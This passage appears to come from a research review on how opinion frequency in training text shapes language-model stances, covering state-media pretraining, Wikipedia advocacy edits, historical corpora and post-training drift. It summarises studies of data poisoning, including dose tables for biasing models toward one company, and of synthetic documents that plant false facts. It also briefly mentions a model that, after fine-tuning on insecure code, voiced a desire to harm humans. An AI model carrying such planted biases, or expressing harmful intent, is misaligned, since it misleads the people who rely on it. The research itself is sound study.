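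They then gave Meta's Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 documents, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model on nearly 80 percent of Chinese-language prompts about Chinese politics, where 50 percent would mean no difference. That is tiny compared with the 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, but the model was trained on them last, without the usual mass of other text mixed in. Tice and colleagues found that late additions have an outsized effect on base models.

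The 80 percent figure also measures how consistently the answers changed, not how much. If every answer became slightly warmer towards the government, the score would be 100 percent, the same as if every answer had become much warmer. Part of the change did not depend on state scripts. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a companion page to the study, reports that further training on general web text from CulturaX also made the answers more favourable, though less so. That text contains some state media, but training on more Chinese text of any kind might have contributed.

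The study's comparisons between languages fit conditional frequency fairly well. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine annotators compared the answers in a blinded evaluation. The annotators found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries with a dominant language, prompts in that language drew more favourable answers about the government than English prompts did where the media were less free. Where the press was free, the answers differed little between the two languages. These results are correlations, and post-training in different languages could explain some of them.

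The language of the prompt only partly separates the two bodies of text. The extra training in Chinese also made answers in other languages more favourable, most of all in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, and therefore many tokens. So the network may treat text as similar to a prompt even when a person would put it in a different category.

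The commercial tests date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since reported that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases substantially more often. This shows that the models have memorized more of the text, which is different from expressing its opinions.

Some developers already treat one-sided text as a problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data on subjects such as LGBT rights, where the law restricts what people can publish. On such subjects, the share of documents supporting a view is a particularly bad guide to the share of people who hold it, because many who disagree cannot safely publish their views.

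### A campaign on Wikipedia

Much smaller bodies of text can affect a model's predictions in a narrow area. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits by a volunteer group, to which Gnauck belongs, that added material on animal welfare to Wikipedia. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the edited passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage had helped the model predict text about animal welfare. In all five repetitions, the ten most influential passages were edits by the group. For general questions about the same companies and people, the edits were no more influential than expected by chance.

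In a second test, they trained one copy of the model on the edits and another on the unrelated passages. Before this training, the model's perplexity on animal welfare text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, was 11.9. It fell to 8.4 after training on the edits and rose to 12.4 after training on the unrelated passages.

These results show that training on a topic improves prediction of that topic, but they don't show that the model's values changed, even though the paper's title refers to "values". A model can get better at predicting arguments for cage-free eggs without becoming more likely to endorse them, just as it can learn to predict both sides of a debate. The comparison passages were about other subjects, so any text on animal welfare might have had a similar effect. The edits also made up half of the fine-tuning data, but would be a tiny fraction of an ordinary corpus.

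### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models entirely on text from before some date, which changes the frequency of nearly every opinion at once. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English dating from 1700 to 1913. To test whether it had been cut off from later history, they measured how well it predicted short descriptions of 2,344 events. Historical models were worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, while the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, varied little with the date of the event.

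That test concerns knowledge, and there is much less evidence about attitudes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", both models continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller one included a stock antisemitic character of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one wrote a demographic analysis with invented and contradictory numbers. After the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group.

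We would expect this contrast if the model followed how often views appear in each kind of text, since hostile text about Jews was common in columns with such headings and presumably rarer in birth notices. But these are single samples, so they show only that the model can produce the prejudice, not how often it would do so across many continuations or how often the prejudice appeared in the corpus.

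*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) tested how well people could predict a language model's answers to twelve moral questions from old opinion surveys. The model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930. The researchers collected one answer to each question in advance, which is enough to score people's guesses but cannot show how the model's probability is divided between opinions.

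Results from historical models also need careful interpretation. TypewriterLM's corpus is 97.7 percent digitised books from Harvard Library's collections, and most of it dates from the nineteenth century, so even a model that mirrored it perfectly would not reflect public opinion in 1913. *Chronologic* (2026) points out that written records in general are a biased sample of past behaviour. Later text can also get into the training data. Luo and colleagues note that talkie-1930 could name the American president of 1936. Post-training on answers written by modern models also brings in modern attitudes, so Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's post-training answers from the wording of old documents.

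A good test would compare many of the base model's continuations with counts of how often each view appears in its training corpus. Historical corpora are small enough to make such counts practical. A researcher could also train one model on text from the 1850s and another on text from the 1900s, then see whether the difference in their answers matches the change in the text.

### How the effect grows with the dose

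Most of these experiments compare text that is present with text that is absent, or one quantity with another. Researchers need to test several quantities to find out whether a view's effect is proportional to its frequency. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes with small amounts of text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the models assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Without the added text, the models did so in 52 to 55 percent of cases.

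The table shows the increase for three of the sizes, averaged over three pairs of companies. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives the approximate token counts in the third column.

| Parameters | Share of corpus | Added tokens | Increase, base model | Increase, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
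| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The effect grew far more slowly than the amount of added text. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in the added text less than doubled the effect, and nearly all of that gain came from the first tenfold increase. Post-training removed most of the effect in the larger models.

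The number of added tokens predicts these results better than their share of the corpus. Adding 260,000 tokens raised the smallest model's score by 9.5 points, and adding 280,000 raised the 709-million-parameter model's by 11.1, although the share was ten times smaller in the second case. The same pattern holds for additions of 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens. If models strictly matched the frequency of views, the share should matter, because a larger sample of the same web also contains more ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus. But the models also differed in size, and larger models may learn more from each example.

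Conditional frequency predicts some levelling-off, because once the added passages make up most of the text that resembles the test, further copies can change the proportions very little. But the scores stopped at around 73 percent, well short of 100. The researchers used only 40 different passages for each pair of companies, so the largest dose repeated each one thousands of times. This repetition may have taught the models those passages without much improving their performance on the 20 held-out ones. Adding new arguments instead of copies might have kept raising the scores for longer.

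Preferences between brands are also easier to change than many moral views. A typical corpus contains little text about whether Citroën is better than Renault on rough roads, but a great deal about whether killing is wrong.

### Proportions and thresholds in a small network

The most detailed series of doses comes from an experiment on grammar. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained networks with only 11.5 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories, and on web text. One rule they studied is that English uses "an" before a vowel. They changed "an" to "a" before vowels in a growing fraction of cases, left the rest of the stories unchanged, and tested how often the trained network still preferred "an". The second column below gives their ratios of evidence for and against the rule as percentages.

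| Evidence for and against "an" | Share for "an" | Tests on which the network preferred "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 23.4 to 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.92 to 1 | 48% | 67% |
| 0.47 to 1 | 32% | 49% |
| 0.32 to 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.11 to 1 | 10% | 13% |
| None for "an" | 0% | 0% |

The decline is gradual, and at several doses the two percentages are close. This supports frequency matching only indirectly, because the last column counts the tests on which the network preferred "an". A network that learned the proportions exactly and treated all words alike would prefer "an" on every test when the evidence was above 50 percent and on none when it was below. The smooth decline must come from differences between test items and between training runs, which were considerable. At 24 percent, the three runs scored 13, 28 and 47 percent.

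Results for a second rule, that the next pronoun after "Sue cried because" should be "she", can be expressed as probabilities. Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names and measured the average difference between the logarithms of the two pronouns' probabilities. That difference corresponds to a probability for "she" over "he" of about 98 percent when 89 percent of the evidence supported "she", 57 percent when the evidence was evenly divided, and 5 percent when none of it supported "she". The network roughly followed the proportions but somewhat exaggerated the majority at the high end.

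In ordinary web text, the outcome looked more like a threshold. The network learned the rule early, choosing "she" on 94 percent of tests after 925 training steps. By step 3,500 it had almost entirely switched to "he", which is more common in the corpus overall, even though evidence for the rule was still appearing at the same rate. In the stories, where the rule has much more support, it survived in all nine runs. Li and Sreedhar expected rules to survive above a critical frequency and collapse below it, but their formula failed to predict that frequency.

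In the collapse, a very small network's predictions shifted from matching a conditional frequency to matching an overall one. Among five published Pythia models, the collapse was deepest in the smaller ones and had disappeared by 410 million parameters. This fits the earlier prediction that a weak predictor will follow overall frequency and a larger one will make more use of the prompt.

The researchers could not reverse the collapse by adding evidence. They inserted sentences in which girls' names led to "she", at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in the stories, but no run recovered the rule in a way that passed their checks. Concentrating the sentences before the point of collapse did not help either. The inserted names differed from those in the tests, so the network had to generalise, and it may have learned the new sentences as a separate kind of text. The network's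 behaviour depended on more than the final balance of evidence.

Grammar is a limited analogy for moral opinions. English has one accepted answer after "Sue cried because", and the competing pattern is a habit of wording with no argument behind it. But people defend opposite views on capital punishment in text of every kind. Researchers could run a similar experiment on opinions by training otherwise identical models on corpora in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the relevant documents support a view, with several runs at each level and the same variety of arguments on both sides. Plotting the models' probabilities for that view against its share of the documents would show whether the probabilities match the percentages, exaggerate them or jump at some point in between.

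## Experiments that hold frequency fixed and change how a claim is presented

If the frequency of a view decides how a model answers, the model should give equal probability to two claims that appear equally often in its training text, however they are written. Conditional frequency allows one exception, since presentation may matter where it changes which prompts a text resembles. The experiments that added text to a web corpus can't settle whether this prediction holds, because the researchers mostly did not know how much related text the corpus already contained. Researchers can avoid that problem by inventing the whole corpus, or by training copies of one model on passages that differ in only one respect.

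### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring expressions and solving equations. Each problem appeared twice, with one correct and one incorrect step-by-step solution. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. For example, a step might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another version, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

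The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability,

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)],

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written for that problem. With random errors there were 12 of these on average, and with a false rule there was only one. Half of the solutions to each problem in the corpus are correct, so a model that reproduces training frequencies scores exactly 50 percent. This is the frequency-matching null, the score to expect if nothing but frequency matters.

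The table shows the results, averaged over four training runs at each size.

| Parameters | Share against all possible random errors | Share against the one random error in the corpus | Problems on which the correct solution beat that error | Share against a consistent false rule | The same, for solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
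| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions received 59.0 percent of the probability when the alternatives contained random errors, nine points more than their frequency would give them. The figure was 59.4 percent with a separate corpus in which a different program made the errors. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 54.5 and 56.8 percent on problems they had not seen.

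The consistent false rule had no such disadvantage. The correct share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, and it fell below 50 mostly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average. The probability of a shorter text is a product of fewer probabilities, so it tends to be higher. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were close to 50 percent. The larger models' shares were also within one percentage point of 50.

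Small networks put some of their probability on wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low scores against random errors do not mean that they preferred errors. On a related set of problems, after training with no false rule, the smallest model assigned only 64.1 percent of the probability to correct answers, while the 86-million-parameter model assigned 99.7 percent.

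The nine-point advantage may be partly an effect of the measure, because the share leaves out any probability the model gives to text other than the correct solution and the listed errors. Suppose a model gives 50 percent to the correct solution, 35 percent to the listed errors and 15 percent to other text. Its share is 50/85, or 59 percent, even though it gave the correct solution exactly the 50 percent that frequency matching requires. This is a possibility, not a finding of the study, but random errors are hard to predict, so some of their probability could easily end up on strings outside the list.

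Frequency still had a large effect in both conditions. When the corpus contained four random errors for each correct solution, the correct share at 86 million parameters fell to 31 percent for solutions of equal length, while frequency matching would give 20 percent. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer on 72 percent of problems if 60 percent of the training solutions were false, and on 90 percent if 80 percent were. Like the "an" tests in the grammar experiment, these last two figures count only which answer the model preferred on each problem, so they show that it followed the majority but not whether it matched the proportions.

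### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the preference

Researchers usually test such preferences by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This gives the correct answer an unfair advantage whenever the falsehood can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions to a problem are wrong but not which of ten possible errors to expect. It gives 50 percent to the correct answer and 5 percent to each error. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single error, although the errors together are just as likely as the correct answer. Krestnikov calls this mass splitting.

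At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had 59.0 percent of the probability when compared with all possible errors, but 77.6 percent when compared with only the one error in the corpus. It was more probable than that error in 87.4 percent of direct comparisons. Relative to the comparison with all errors, the two single-error measures overstate the excess above 50 percent by factors of about three and four.

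Mass splitting also undermined an explanation that Krestnikov had proposed in an earlier version of the paper, that training favours whatever the network can describe most briefly. Correct solutions all follow a compact set of rules, whereas a network has to memorise random errors one by one. Splitting one false rule into several should therefore make the false answers harder to learn and help the correct ones. With two false rules instead of one, the correct answer's success rate in direct comparisons did rise from 47 to 79 percent, but its share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The false answers kept about the same total probability, divided between more strings.

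A further test lengthened a single false rule by adding constants for the network to store. The correct share rose from 55.6 percent with one constant to 71.8 percent with 64 when measured against the error in the corpus, as the compression explanation predicted. It fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent when measured against all the errors the rule could have produced. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that these experiments demonstrate compression as the mechanism and kept compression only as a motivation for the work.

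The rule with one constant was an exception to the main finding. It is false but consistent, yet the correct solution scored above 50 percent against it at every model size. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

Whether the network can predict the error from the problem does seem to matter. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9 percent when a program picked errors at random from a list, and 43.4 percent when one visible digit in the problem determined which error on the same list was used. The correct solution still received 65 percent against the error that the digit selected. The models may have become less sure of the correct answer without moving toward the false one, but the saved results aren't enough to tell.

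### From arithmetic to ideologies

Opinions on capital punishment have no answer key, so "the correct answer gains nine points" has no direct counterpart for values. The part of the result about structure might carry over. A coherent minority ideology resembles the consistent false rule more than the random errors, because its adherents' views on one subject help predict their views on the next. For example, someone who believes all taxation is theft will probably have a predictable opinion on inheritance tax. Scattered objections with no common principle are closer to the random errors.

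If the analogy holds, an ideology would keep its share of the probability, while an equally common collection of unrelated objections might lose some. Frequency would then be a slightly biased guide to a model's values, because the model would favour views that belong to systems. But Krestnikov tested no competing real-world belief systems and lists them as an open problem. The analogy is also imperfect, because unusual opinions come with reasons and phrasing that recur across writers, so few of them are as unpredictable as a random slip in algebra.

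The closest evidence from ordinary prose comes from 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of the training text, Krestnikov replaced names by one fixed scheme, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models preferred the original version in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons, so consistent falsehoods again did about as well as the truth. These paragraphs still concern facts rather than values, and the comparison is rougher than the one with mathematical solutions because most pairs differ in length.

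Mass splitting applies directly to opinions. Suppose nearly all supporters of a policy say "it is fair", while some opponents call it expensive, others unworkable and others illegal. A researcher who compares "it is fair" with "it is unworkable" could find a strong preference for the policy even if the model divides its probability equally between the two sides. Sampling free text and sorting the answers by stance avoids the problem because all the objections are then counted together.

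### Assertion and description in writing about animals

The most direct experiment on how writing style affects a model's values concerns animal welfare. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about farms, laboratories, pets and wildlife. The passages in each pair share a topic but differ in one of ten linguistic features. In one pair, one passage mentions "a moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and the other mentions "a protocol" for doing so.

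For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had it and another copy on the 100 that lacked it. They did this five times with Llama 3.2 1B and five times with the larger Mistral 7B, producing 200 fine-tuned models.

The test had 50 questions, each with two possible completions. One endorsed a conclusion favourable to animals, while the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion, for example that the benefits outweighed the harm. Both used nearly the same vocabulary about animals, so that a model could not score well just by becoming familiar with those words. The preference score is the average log probability per token of the favourable completion minus that of the other one.

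The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with each feature than after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Contrast | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "conclusively confirmed" or "preliminary" | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | "cruelty" or "contamination risk" | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | "trembling, frightened" or "motionless" | +0.171 | +0.043* |
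| Evaluation | "admirable" or a neutral report | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative | a sequence of events or a list of facts | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severity of harm | deep wounds or no sign of distress | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Nearness in time | "right now" or "years ago" | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Perspective | first person or third person | +0.003* | no significant effect |
| Concrete detail | sights and sounds or an abstract account | −0.064 | −0.072 |
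| Hedging | "possibly" or a plain statement | −0.142 | −0.095 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Llama scored 0.774 before fine-tuning, 0.863 after training on evaluative passages, and about 0.70 after training on their neutral counterparts. The gap of 0.164 between the last two scores means that the favourable completion's advantage in probability was about 18 percent larger per token after evaluative training. Vivid description had the opposite effect. Llama scored 0.679 after training on passages about cold steel and scraping claws, compared with 0.742 after training on abstract accounts of the same scenes. On Mistral, the effect of evaluation was less than a quarter as large and could have been due to chance, though the effects of hedging and concrete detail replicated well.

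Much of the benefit on Llama was a smaller drop in score. Both base models already preferred the favourable completion on 48 of the 50 questions, and most of the fine-tuned Llama models scored below the original. For example, training on passages with emotion words reduced the score to 0.656, while training on the versions without them reduced it to 0.485. The 48 out of 50 may be inflated by mass splitting, because each question included only one of the many ways to disagree with the favourable conclusion. Differences between fine-tuned models are easier to trust, since every model was tested on the same pairs.

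Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only about the scene from text that describes one. This rules out the number of documents about animals as a predictor of the model's stance, but it is weaker evidence against the number of views expressed. A passage that calls neglect a form of cruelty expresses a view, and one that refers to a contamination risk expresses none, so the two conditions contained different numbers of pro-welfare statements. Counting those statements would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect.

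The results for certainty and hedging are harder to explain by how often views appear. Whether sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is in a shaft has little to do with how people should treat it, yet the contrast between certain and hedged claims had the largest effect on Llama. The test may partly explain this, since the researchers note that the favourable completions tended to be more declarative and the others more concessive. Training on blunt sentences could therefore raise the probability of the favourable completions because they are blunt. A test in which half the favourable completions were hedged and half the unfavourable ones were declarative would separate style from stance.

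In a stage of the project they later abandoned, Brazilek and Dunn measured perplexity, as the earlier study of Wikipedia edits had, and found strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging. The effects nearly disappeared once the passages in each pair contained the same words about animals. The models had learned the vocabulary of animal welfare without adopting a stance. According to *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the earlier study, the volunteer group aims to keep all its edits factual and reliable. If the newer results apply to pretraining, such edits would transmit less of a stance than openly evaluative writing.

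Wording also mattered when the training text was survey answers. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give low ratings to statements expressing one chosen value, such as achievement or conformity. They then checked whether the models' judgments of everyday disputes from Reddit moved in the same direction. The judgments did so in all three models for self-direction, achievement and security, but in none for conformity, even though the survey ratings had changed. The effect of training carried over more reliably for statements about taking action than for statements about restraint or deference.

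### Formal style and trusted sources

Two documents can make the same claim in the same words and still differ in how reliable they look. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this difference affects what a model learns by writing conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of facts, such as a birthplace and an employer, and five in another style gave a different set. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all the texts, they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

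The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version for 63.9 percent of the facts, and over the social media version for 60.7 percent. It favoured well-spelled text over misspelled text for 59.5 percent. It favoured newspapers and scientific reports about equally often. Each comparison involved only two versions, so mass splitting did not inflate these figures, but they too show only how often the model favoured a version, not by how much. In a series of Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

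When Li and colleagues phrased questions like a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version for 64.8 percent of the facts. A simple form of conditional frequency would predict that the model favours the version in the biographies written like novels, because their style matches the question's.

Their explanation is that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test it, they added neutral biographies that supported one side or the other for some of the people, and measured the model's preference on the rest. The preference for newspapers disappeared when both styles had equal support, and reversed when the novels' facts had nine times as much. In a related experiment, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) marked statements with tags that stood for a reliable or an unreliable source. Models that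 had learned the difference later absorbed more from statements with the reliable tag, though the effect was small.

This weighting is compatible with the ideal predictor, which also uses clues about a text's source. The weight still comes from frequencies in the corpus, but it depends on how often a type of source agrees with others rather than how often the particular claim appears.

A newer experiment found that the names attached to a claim had little effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Different versions of the documents cited well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none at all, and training instilled the false facts about equally well with each version. Replacing technical language with lay language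 weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered more whether the documents were consistent with one another and whether they stated the claim directly.

The two results need not conflict. Li and colleagues included two conflicting versions of each fact in the same small dataset, whereas the documents in the newer study all supported one version. A source's apparent reliability may matter mainly when sources disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on conflicting claims in the prompt rather than in the training text. Models favoured the more credible source, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

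Slocum and colleagues also found that the same number of documents was more effective for some claims than for others. The model readily accepted plausible falsehoods, such as one about a golfer's career decisions, but its acceptance of a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was much less robust. On most of the tests, the probability the model had assigned to a false claim beforehand accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in success. This is roughly what we would expect from frequency if the original corpus counts too, since physics textbooks contradict the gravity claim and few documents mention the golfer.

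None of these experiments on source quality used opinions, but a similar weighting could make a model's answers differ from a simple count of documents. Suppose 80 of 100 newspaper articles and 40 of 100 blog posts support a policy. By count, support is 60 percent. If the network gives each newspaper article twice the weight of a blog post, support rises to 67 percent. In a corpus like Olmo 2's midtraining mix, where news outlets lean much further left than blogs, this weighting would make the model lean further left than the corpus does by document count.

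## What post-training does to the leanings a base model has learned

Most people only see answers from assistants, which are models that have been through post-training. Post-training can shift a model's stances quickly, sometimes with examples that never mention the topic, but some differences between base models survive it. An assistant's opinions are therefore only a partial guide to the views in its pretraining data.

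### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines an assistant's character from those the base model already knows. On their account, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in the corpus. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about one persona, the Assistant. If an example pairs a rude question with a patient reply, it shifts weight toward personas that would reply patiently. Post-training narrows the distribution but doesn't reduce it to a single fixed character, so the Assistant can still vary from one conversation to the next.

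In the formula for averaging over sources, this amounts to changing the weights, P(k | x), but not each source's opinions, P(v | k, x). Suppose that patient explainers write 10 percent of a corpus's text about some policy, and that 75 percent of their text favours it, compared with 45 percent of everyone else's. Overall support in the corpus is then 48 percent. If post-training raises the explainers' weight from 10 to 90 percent, support in the model's answers rises to 72 percent, even if no post-training example mentions the policy.

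An assistant's values would then follow the views associated with its persona in the corpus, not the average opinion. This is a form of conditional frequency in which post-training, as well as the prompt, determines which text is relevant. Marks and colleagues don't discuss shares of opinion, but their account implies this prediction.

Narrow training can have broad effects. One model fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm humans. Another, trained to use archaic bird names, answered that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. Its training examples did not mention the number of states, but archaic bird names and that number appear together in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on insecure code had no such broad effect when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request does not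 suggest malice.

These results support the idea that one trait brings associated traits with it, but they don't show that a model's opinions match the proportions found among Assistant-like writers in the corpus. To test that, a researcher would have to decide which writers are Assistant-like before seeing the model's answers, and then count those writers' views.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They describe a range of possibilities, from a network that has no goals beyond those of its personas to one that has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. They expect much longer post-training to give a network more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no persona.

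They also report a result that the simplest version of the account doesn't easily explain. In a typical test, a user promises to flip a coin and ask the model a harmless question about dice if it lands heads, or ask it to plan the poisoning of a city's water if it lands tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 such prompts, its base model typically divided the probability about evenly. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even for text that was supposed to come from the user. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters the model writes.

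The online essay *llms roleplay characters* contends that the major labs other than Anthropic have made almost no effort to give the Assistant a coherent character. Those labs, it says, want the Assistant to be cheerful, helpful and truthful and never to embarrass the company, and they leave the base model to work out "what kind of person acts like that". If this is right, an assistant's opinions on matters its developers never considered may depend on what people who write in a customer-service voice tend to believe.

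### When stances change during post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict example answers with much the same loss as in pretraining. Many developers then use preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through both stages. At regular intervals, the researchers collected the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

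Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifted the model's stances early in training, toward those in the examples. The researchers compared WildChat and Alpaca, two datasets that developers use to teach general instruction-following. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3 percent of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca consists of machine-generated tasks, and 67 percent of its relevant examples were supportive. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training steps. When it was trained on Alpaca, its neutral share rose by only 1 point and its supportive share by 15.

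Preference optimisation with two popular datasets had less effect. The better and worse answers in those datasets differed mostly in style, so they carried little information about which stance to take. On climate change, however, the supportive share rose by 20 points with one method (PPO) and 27 with another (SimPO), so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the changes as minimal seems too strong for some topics.

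To test training on pairs of answers that clearly disagree, researchers generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as better, direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised support on immigration by 53 points. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) hardly changed the model's stances in either case, probably because it penalises departures from the model it starts with.

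Bhatia and colleagues leave the role of pretraining to future work. Their results still matter for studying it, because an assistant's stance on immigration may reflect GPT-3.5's answers on the subject more than it reflects text from the web.

### Varying a group's share from 0 to 100 percent

Liu and colleagues have run a post-training experiment that varies a view's share of the training data. They took questions from OpinionQA on which two groups of Americans have different majority answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair of groups, they put half of the questions into the training data, each reworded in 25 ways, and held out the other half. They built 11 versions of the data, in which one group's majority answer was the target in 0, 10, 20 and so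 on up to 100 percent of the examples.

Three base models went through five training sequences built from three methods:

- SFT trains the model to predict the target answer.
- DPO raises the probability of the chosen group's answer relative to the other group's, measured against the model's starting point.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model produce eight answers, rewards those that match the target, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

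Every sequence began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the base models otherwise just picked the first option. The researchers used balanced data in every stage except the last, unless they were testing an existing preference.

They measured the result with two scores. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the majority of group 1 and group 2,

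agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

The amplification score measures how far agreement goes beyond the training share p, in the direction away from 0.5. It equals agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5.

Suppose Democratic answers make up 70 percent of the training data. The model matches the Democratic majority on 83 of the 100 party questions covered by that data, the Republican majority on 15 and neither on 2. Agreement is 83/98, or about 85 percent, so amplification is about 15 points.

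The table averages the published amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups. It leaves out the mixtures of 0, 50 and 100 percent, where a majority can't be amplified. A model whose agreement with a group always equalled that group's share of the training data would score 0, and one that always gave the more common group's answer would score 25.

| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
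|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 points | −5.0 points |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, all five sequences amplified the majority on average. Only one of the 45 combinations of model, groups and sequence had a negative score. The effect persisted when Liu and colleagues diluted the opinion data with general tasks, and when they started from already post-trained models.

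On uncovered questions, which the training data did not answer, agreement still moved toward the more common group, but by less. Most of the change came between shares of 30 and 70 percent, after which the scores levelled off. The models may have shifted on these questions because they learned in pretraining which opinions tend to go together, as persona selection would suggest. Some of the uncovered questions may also closely resemble covered ones, which would make the transfer less impressive.

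### Whether the probabilities are amplified

As in the grammar experiment, a score that counts only the most probable answer can exaggerate a majority. If 70 percent of the training examples for every question gave the Democratic answer, a model that assigned that answer a 70 percent probability would score 100 percent for agreement and 30 points for amplification.

Liu and colleagues were aware that counting only the top answer loses information, so they repeated the analysis with the model's full distribution over the options. Their second agreement score uses the average distance d between two sets of answers:

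agreement = 1/2 + [d(model, group 2) − d(model, group 1)] / [2 d(group 1, group 2)].

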